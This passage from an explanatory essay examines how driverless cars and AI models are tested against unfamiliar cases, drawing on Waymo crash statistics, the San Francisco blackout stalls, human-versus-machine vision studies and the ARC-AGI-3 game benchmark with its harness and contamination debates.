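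Simulation, like every other test, also requires somebody to think of the scenario. Automatic search partly removes this limit. In one example that Feng and colleagues generated, a vehicle cut in so that the car had to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused a crash. No engineer had to devise that sequence. However, the program could only use lane changes, braking and acceleration, so it could not have produced a scenario with an elephant on the road. A language model could suggest stranger scenes for a world model to simulate, but its suggestions would also come from what people have already written about.

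Engineers may foresee a hazard and be able to generate it in simulation, yet their cars may still handle it badly on the road. A Chinese column by 具身研习社 (2026), *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (its title asks why world models get stuck at roadworks), reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, and 3,871 in June because some might enter closed construction zones at high speed. Waymo's announcement that February had included a flooded street among its scenes. The column assumes that such ordinary hazards were in the training system before the cars went into service, but offers no evidence for this. It rightly adds that the recalls don't prove a flaw in the world model.

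A last objection is that a car that improves after practising on simulated rare cases may only have a wider training set and be no better at generalising. A similar doubt arises in research on machine maintenance, where engineers try to improve learned systems by adding physical knowledge, sometimes through the training data. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 such studies in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional methods, but the review found too little evidence for some claims that physical knowledge overcomes the known weaknesses of purely data-driven systems, such as poor generalisation.

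A car that brakes for elephants is safer around them than one that doesn't, whatever the reason it brakes. But for the next surprise, it matters whether the car learned from simulation about elephants or about large obstacles in general. Engineers can find out by training one car on simulated elephants and lions and another on the same number of ordinary scenes, then testing both on longhorn cattle, which neither car has seen.

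### Checking a simulator on cases nobody has observed

Researchers can't compare a simulation with the real event until the real event happens, but they can measure how often the simulator correctly predicted earlier kinds of events that had not been used to build it.

They could do this with past events by removing every recording of, say, electric scooters from the simulator's training data. They would then describe scooters to the simulator, run the driving software in the scenes it produced, and compare the software's behavior there with its behavior around real scooters. This would be expensive if the simulator were built on a model trained on web videos, because they would have to remove scooters from that model's training data as well.

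A company could test its simulator against future events if it stopped changing the simulator, deposited its predictions with an outside body, and waited for some of the events to occur. It could also stage a few of them. For example, pulling a life-size model elephant on wheels across a test track would show whether the simulated lidar readings and the car's simulated braking were realistic, but not whether the simulated elephant moved like a real one.

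If a simulator correctly predicted whether a car would cope with 60 out of 60 kinds of event that were new to the simulator, testers could use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 5% of such kinds. The car would have to fail in a fair number of the 60, because a simulator that always predicts success looks accurate when the car nearly always copes. The claim also depends on future surprises being no harder to simulate than the 60 were. This is still an assumption about the unknown, but a weaker one than assuming that future surprises will resemble past cases.

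Testing a driving system in a simulator measures only the machine's side of the comparison. Researchers could measure the human side by having people drive through the same simulated scenes, but volunteers who know that something strange is about to happen, and that it can't hurt them, may drive differently from commuters. Whether the machine is better on average also depends on how often each case occurs, which researchers can learn only from real roads.

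## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Rare situations arise on real roads at their natural rate, so researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers by counting the crashes of each over enough miles, without listing the possible situations in advance. Researchers have taken this approach further in driving than in any other field. Crashes are easy to count, and the police already record those of human drivers.

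### How many miles a comparison needs

In 2016, when Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

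It takes much longer to show that a fleet is better than people. If h is the human death rate per mile and m is the fleet's, the number of miles needed is

n = m × ((1.645 + z)/(h − m))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and z depends on the desired chance that the fleet passes the test if its true rate is m. For a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, n is about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of passing (z = 0) and about 11 billion for an 80% chance (z = 0.84). The same report's figure of 8.8 billion miles, which is easy to confuse with these, is the distance needed to measure a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, without comparing it to the human rate.

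| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

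Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release their cars. They also warned that the human rate changes over time, since it had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. But because the formula squares the gap between h and m, a fleet that is far better than people needs far fewer miles to show it, especially for injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Companies have since put driverless cars into service, so the miles have accumulated after release.

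### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human baseline:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
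| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Under the Poisson method, which is standard for rare independent events and which Waymo uses for its crash rates, 3 observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if the report has not arrived in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

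Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, which excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city. They also raised the human figure for "any reported injury" because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They did not make this correction to the other two human figures.

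A driverless car company's own figures count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because they cover only its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing the company's figures with the number of crashes per mile in national statistics therefore makes the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

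### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The study is a preprint, and it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures because companies don't have to publish theirs and only Waymo does.

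The main difficulty was that federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people often fail to report crashes that injure someone. Waymo had dealt with this by raising the crash figure for human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues lowered the figure for driverless cars. They read the companies' description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. Of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, they judged that 25 would have been reported and 39 might have been, and they counted all 64.

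Driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The reduction is probably between 60% and 75% (95% confidence interval).

The result depends a lot on how three people read those descriptions. Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, if they had counted all 372 incidents, and 0.5 if they had counted only the 25 clear cases. Neither would be a fair comparison, and there is some evidence that they judged sensibly. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. Injury crashes, which take less judgement to classify, were 81% rarer for Waymo than for people, close to the 82% that Waymo found with a different method and later data.

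The results differ considerably between cities. The intervals in the last column come from applying the Poisson method to the number of Waymo crashes, and they treat the human rate as exact.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
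| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 (0.13–3.7) |

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on only two crashes. The interval for that estimate runs from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its baseline for the city.

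In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Much of the disagreement comes from the human baselines. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, but without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. The rest is probably mainly because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city itself. Waymo's baseline suits the comparison better because it gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive, but it also involves more modelling by the company that benefits from it. Even with the wider area, Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though Waymo's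 cars had only five injury crashes there.

Two groups with different interests and methods therefore agree that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in these places, though they agree much less about the size of the difference in any one city.

### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo's cars have driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that calculation assumed no fatal crashes. In August 2026, Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars. In two of them, human drivers ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against the side of another empty Waymo. Nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of the three.

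These crashes should be counted because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong, and leaving out blameless crashes on one side only would bias the comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 cases of human drivers being involved in a fatal crash in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. A count of three is consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the data can't show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, though they don't suggest that the cars are worse either. The absence of fatal crashes in the IIHS study is even weaker evidence, because average human drivers would have had only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none.

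Waymo accepts this and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it needs about 900 million miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference. In an earlier version of its data, Waymo reported 170.7 million miles through the end of 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, it would reach 900 million in about three more years.

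Small numbers also make it easy to reach the opposite conclusion. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objected that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. The choice of human drivers also matters, because professional drivers in New York are a different comparison group from average drivers in Phoenix.

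### Sober drivers, newer cars and slower roads

The average driver is sometimes drunk, distracted or exhausted. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%.

As a rough calculation, suppose that none of those crashes had happened, that the three groups do not overlap, and that crashes with serious injuries have the same causes as fatal ones. The human baseline then falls by 53.5%, from 58 serious crashes to 27, and Waymo's 3 are still 89% fewer. This comparison favors humans, because Waymo's count still includes crashes in which drunk drivers hit its cars. The same adjustment reduces the expected number of fatal crashes from six to about three, the number Waymo has had. So Waymo's advantage in serious injuries does not seem to depend on including drunk drivers in the baseline, but it may have no advantage over sober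 drivers in deaths.

Waymo says it compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to measure the cars' effect on traffic as it is, and because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. (Waymo's simulated attentive driver from the previous section avoids the second problem, but only in reconstructed crashes.) Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars either with all drivers or with sober, attentive ones. A city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis may reasonably care about the average driver. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs the comparison with sober, attentive drivers, which nobody has made with real crashes.

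The vehicles also differ. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer human-driven cars were safer than human-driven cars in general, but the difference was small compared with Waymo's lead.

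Differences in roads and speeds are harder to correct for. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's, happened on roads with a limit above 45. Slow crashes injure fewer people, but Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Darkness may instead bias the comparison against Waymo. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of the human ones, possibly because Waymo's cars drive more at night than people do.

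Waymo's cars are also often empty, as they were in nearly half of their 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate without making its driving safer, but they can't explain the 82% reduction in crashes in which an airbag deployed, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### A record of many programs

Waymo's software changed repeatedly over the course of these miles. More than a third of them were driven in the first half of 2026, and more than four fifths after the IIHS study ended. The record is therefore an average over many versions of the software, most of which are no longer in use. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from several versions, and even several manufacturers, when they study safety technology such as emergency braking, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for statistical analysis.

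Both points are fair, but they mean the record can't quickly reveal a bad update. In early 2026 the fleet drove nearly 4 million miles a week. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes, they would go from about one every 23 weeks to one every 8 weeks, and it could take a year or more to be sure the rate had changed. Minor injuries would give a faster warning if they tripled too, because injury crashes would rise from about 2.6 a week to nearly 8. Waymo relies on other evidence to approve each new version, including simulation and a structured safety case.

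The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo operates. Its cities get hardly any snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and warned that current data collection could not keep track of a large expansion. The results don't carry over to other companies either. Cruise, a competitor, had 41 driverless crashes in the same period that may have been reportable, but it never published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. It withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian.

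The journalist David Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question is not settled even for Waymo's cities. He points, among other things, to mistakes that people would not make, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds by asking how often such mistakes happen compared with the ones that people make and the cars don't, which is the right question for judging whether the cars are safer on average.

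Waymo makes the related argument that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not cope with the difficult situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks finite training must fail on open roads. At 850,000 miles per lifetime, the record covers about 320 lifetimes of driving, and it must include many odd loads, blown tyres and confused cyclists that nobody had listed in advance. But the argument is convincing only for surprises that affect one car at a time.

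### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, they also request confirmation from Waymo's remote staff that it is safe to proceed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that the requests piled up, and cars waited in the street for an answer. Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives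 a similar figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. That probably also refers to stoppages, since Waymo told the state regulator that only 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

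Cars that can each handle a dark signal can still fail together when their requests to staff form a queue. Waymo has not disclosed how many staff it had, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day the fleet sends 100 an hour, and no car waits long. During the blackout it sends 900. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another half an hour. Each car behaves as it did the day before, and testing one car at one dark junction would have revealed no fault. Lost mobile connections may have made things worse, as experts suspected in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

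Crash statistics include hardly any of this. A car that stalls in a junction is counted only if something hits it, and a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance is not counted as a traffic casualty. CPUC, the California commission that licenses passenger services, acknowledged that neither of its programmes for driverless cars required companies to report stoppages in detail. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when the commission's officials asked for the number of stalled cars in January 2026, Waymo's representative mentioned a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles and declined to say more, citing trade secrets.

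### When every car has the same driver

Better reporting would add stoppages to the statistics, but a rate per mile would still not show how many cars stopped at once, which is what made the stoppages serious. If 800 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of getting stuck in a junction during a blackout, 8 get stuck on average, and almost never more than 20. If 800 cars run the same software, and a blackout has a 1% chance of triggering a fault in all of them, the average is also 8, so the rate is the same. But in one blackout out of a hundred, all 800 cars stop at once. Other drivers can steer around 8 stationary cars scattered over a city, but 800 can stop ambulances from getting through.

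Shared faults also undermine the confidence intervals, which assume that crashes happen independently. Over its whole history, Waymo has had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers over the same distance. Infobae puts its fleet at nearly 4,000 cars. If 1.4% of them crashed seriously on the same day, that difference would disappear. The cause might be a faulty update, an earthquake, or a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock listed as a new source of risk. Nothing suggests that such a day is likely, but the 271 million miles are poor evidence that it isn't, because the relevant sample is the number of times something has affected the whole fleet. Waymo has run a public driverless service since 2020. By the rule of three, six years without such an event would show only that it happens less than about once every two years, and the fleet was much smaller for most of that time.

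Human drivers can also fail together. During the blackout, they clogged San Francisco so badly that police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. Nobody has published a count of the human-driven cars that blocked junctions or delayed ambulances, so the episode does not prove that Waymo's cars did more harm per car than people did. One clear difference is that a human driver can usually move when a firefighter shouts at them to, without waiting for a call centre.

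Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?" He and another specialist, Missy Cummings, want additional permits to be required for fleets above a certain size, to ensure that operators can handle large-scale failures, according to Carrier Management (2025). Koopman has also said that safety dashboards with aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and gridlock.

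Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. It has since started giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and has promised better emergency procedures. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised but would not say how many remote staff it has for each car.

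The update addresses the cause that Waymo identified, and it may well prevent a repeat of that Saturday. But cars will now cross more dark junctions without a person checking, and the 7,000 successful crossings are only partial evidence of how well they will do it, since staff had approved some of them. Koopman's question about earthquakes also remains open. Waymo changed how its cars handle blackouts after one had revealed the problem, much as KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training after the cyclic attack.

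Regulators could learn something about fleet-wide failures before the next one by requiring a drill in which several hundred cars request help within the same ten minutes. They could measure how long the last car waits and how soon the company clears a route for a fire engine, then repeat the drill with the cars cut off from the mobile network. Rehearsing for an earthquake that also breaks up the roads would be much harder.

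## Tests built to be unfamiliar

Human drivers and driverless cars rarely face the same surprises on real roads. In a laboratory, researchers can give people and machines identical cases that should be new to both. They have done this with distorted photographs and, more recently, puzzle games that have no instructions.

### Distorted photographs

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 neural networks on the same 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and photographs redone in the style of a painting. The people sat in a darkened room, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 labels, such as chair, dog or airplane. They made 85,120 choices in total.

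A few years earlier, people had been far better than networks at this. By 2021 the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets. The biggest improvement came from larger training sets rather than new designs. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did much better than those trained on about one million.

Some of this improvement may come from training on similar images, since larger training sets can contain more of the distortions. Geirhos and colleagues think the 400 million images used to train the network CLIP probably included few of the exact distortions, but more grey or low-contrast pictures than other networks' training sets did.

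Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. The researchers measured this with error consistency:

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e)

Here c is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their mistakes are unrelated. If each observer is right 80% of the time, e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If c is 84%, κ is 0.5. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that even the best of the 52 networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with one another.

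A machine whose mistakes differ from people's will fail on some pictures that people recognise, so it won't outperform them in every case. People also can't predict its mistakes from which pictures they find hard themselves.

Showing people each image for only a fifth of a second probably favoured the networks. Geirhos and colleagues chose this limit because the networks process an image in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time. Li and colleagues, who designed distortions to be new even to web-scale models, gave people 2.5 seconds to look and 2 more to answer. Even so, the best models were far ahead of the best person when stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark covered the picture. The best models and the best person were close on the three distortions that break up outlines, and people beat every model on the strongest version of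 one of these.

However, this compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, chosen separately for each distortion and strength. This favours the larger group. The winning model can also change from one distortion to the next, so the result doesn't show that any single model beats people throughout.

### Grading pictures by how hard people find them

Li and colleagues could check whether their distortions were new because LAION, the collection they compared them with, is public. Companies often keep their training data secret. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid this problem by grading distortions according to how much they harm human performance. Their score is

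Δ = (mean of ℓ on distorted pictures − mean of ℓ on undistorted pictures)/s

where ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)) for a person with accuracy p, and s is the standard deviation of ℓ on undistorted pictures. Suppose people are right about 95% of the time on clear pictures, so that ℓ is 2.94, and s is 0.5. A blur that reduces their accuracy to 80% lowers ℓ to 1.39 and scores about −3.1. Any kind of noise that reduces accuracy by the same amount gets the same score, however different it looks.

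Xu and colleagues applied this to the human data from 2021, which included 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They used a statistical clustering method to sort the scores into four bands, then looked for the models whose mistakes most resembled people's. The candidates included convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text.

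| Band | Human accuracy | Models with the most human-like mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | close to that on undistorted pictures | not ranked, since there are few mistakes to compare |
| Near | moderately lower | vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far | much lower, but above chance | vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme | at the level of guessing | excluded, since the pictures contain too little information |

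No model came close to the level of agreement between people in either ranked band. The ranking also does not measure accuracy. In the near band, vision transformers made the least human-like mistakes but were often at least as accurate as the other models.

Grading by human difficulty puts all distortions on one scale and requires no information from the companies that trained the models. It also identifies unrecognisable pictures, which make the difference between people and machines look smaller. If a quarter of the pictures in a test are unrecognisable, people and machines both get about 6% of those right by guessing, and a 20-point difference on the remaining pictures shrinks to 15 points across the whole test.

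But the method measures how hard a picture is for people, which is different from how unfamiliar it is. Thick fog makes objects hard to recognise even for someone who sees it every week, while a picture in strange colours may be new to people and still easy. A distortion in the far band could also be very familiar to a machine trained on it. The method is weakest on cases that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as the traffic lights on a trailer, because it would put them in the mildest band. The scores are also rather uncertain, since each is based on only four people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

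If the training data are public, testers could combine the two methods by finding pictures that are absent from the data but easy for people, then checking how often the machine fails on them.

### Puzzle games without instructions

Chollet wants test tasks to be new to both a system and its developers. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds such tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's newest test, a collection of 135 computer games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One of the public games is like a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules learned so far.

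The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that factual knowledge from the web would help little. A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can block one another. The games also had to differ from existing video games and from one another. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

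The foundation published 25 of the games and divided the rest into 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder, and by design most of their rules do not appear in the public ones. The foundation showed why this is necessary by releasing a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public game. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, scored 0% on its own on a variant of one public game, but 97.1% with software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that software.

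Private games make it harder to memorise solutions, but testing a company's model on the semi-private set means sending pictures of the games to the company's servers. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this creates a small risk of leaks. The fully private games are reserved for a competition in which winners must publish their code.

### How people set the standard

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who had no special training. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt per person. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people had completed every level.

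ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but most individual attempts failed. In the data published with its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. The success rate on the harder private games was probably lower.

A forum user, momom2, called ARC-AGI-3's contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. This is a fair complaint about the slogan, because the human figure is 100% only because the designers left out games that people couldn't solve. The test therefore contains no games that machines can solve and people can't, and a machine that beats people at it does so on games chosen because people can solve them. Waymo's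 replay of fatal crashes had the opposite bias, since people had crashed in every case.

The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the machine made and h is roughly the median number among people who completed that level. A machine that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A machine can't score more for a game than the levels it completed are worth, however few moves it made.

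Low scores can therefore understate what a machine can do. A machine that completed only the first level of each five-level game, using 3.7 times as many moves as the baseline, would score about 0.5% in total. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester also fell short of 100%, scoring 48% on the public games.

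### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

The best scores on the semi-private games rose quickly in 2026. The July figure comes from the foundation's own report on Claude Opus 5.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | the foundation's | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | the foundation's | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | the foundation's | 62.7% |
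| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The March score follows rules that the foundation revised in April, when it changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player. The dispute was still about these two September scores when Live Science published *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* in October. Later models can hardly improve on 99.9%, but they could still score higher on the foundation's harness.

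A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It sends the game's pictures to the model and the model's moves to the game, and it determines what the model can remember. OpenAI had complained in July that the foundation's harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest entries too. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

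ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both arrangements at six levels of reasoning effort. With the foundation's harness, now called the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With OpenAI's context management, it scored 96.7% without extra reasoning and up to 99.9% with it, so memory was apparently the main obstacle.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It will now publish both kinds of result.

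The arrangement with better memory seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, while the other arrangement deletes the machine's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's settings are also not specific to these games, unlike the software that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1%, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. Live Science describes OpenAI's software as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be right, since anyone can use the features with OpenAI's models but a competitor would have to build its own version.

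The human and machine tests still differ in some ways. The score counts moves but not thinking, and the human testers had a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes per game. The machine's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Astra beat the human baseline on the foundation's measure. In a run at maximum effort with OpenAI's context management, it used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Even its 62.7% score on the Standard harness is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, which was for easier games.

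### New skill or familiar format

OpenAI treats Astra as the beginning of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science. In its launch post, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize foundation, as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation itself calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop says the evidence for calling it AGI is still lacking, TNW reports.

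Astra's success on private games is evidence that it generalised, because the rules of those games mostly don't appear in the public ones and Astra needed far fewer moves than trying every possibility would have taken. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote itself compact notes, in its own shorthand, about where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order, as one would expect from a player working out the rules. However, the examples ARC Prize gives come from public games, which OpenAI could have used in training.

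In the foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. These tests also had private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers could get around them. A model invents similar tasks, solves them and trains on the solutions that pass an automatic check, possibly millions of times. Each private task is still new to the model, but it closely resembles many that the model has practised on.

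The foundation believes this happened with the earlier tests, either deliberately or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the test or which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the ARC tests use for those numbers.

ARC-AGI-3 may be open to the same method. All its games use the same grid size and a small set of controls, and start with an easy level. The foundation released three sample games in July 2025, so developers had over a year to produce imitations before Astra came out. The semi-private games had also passed through OpenAI's servers during tests of its earlier models. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on those games or on imitations, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

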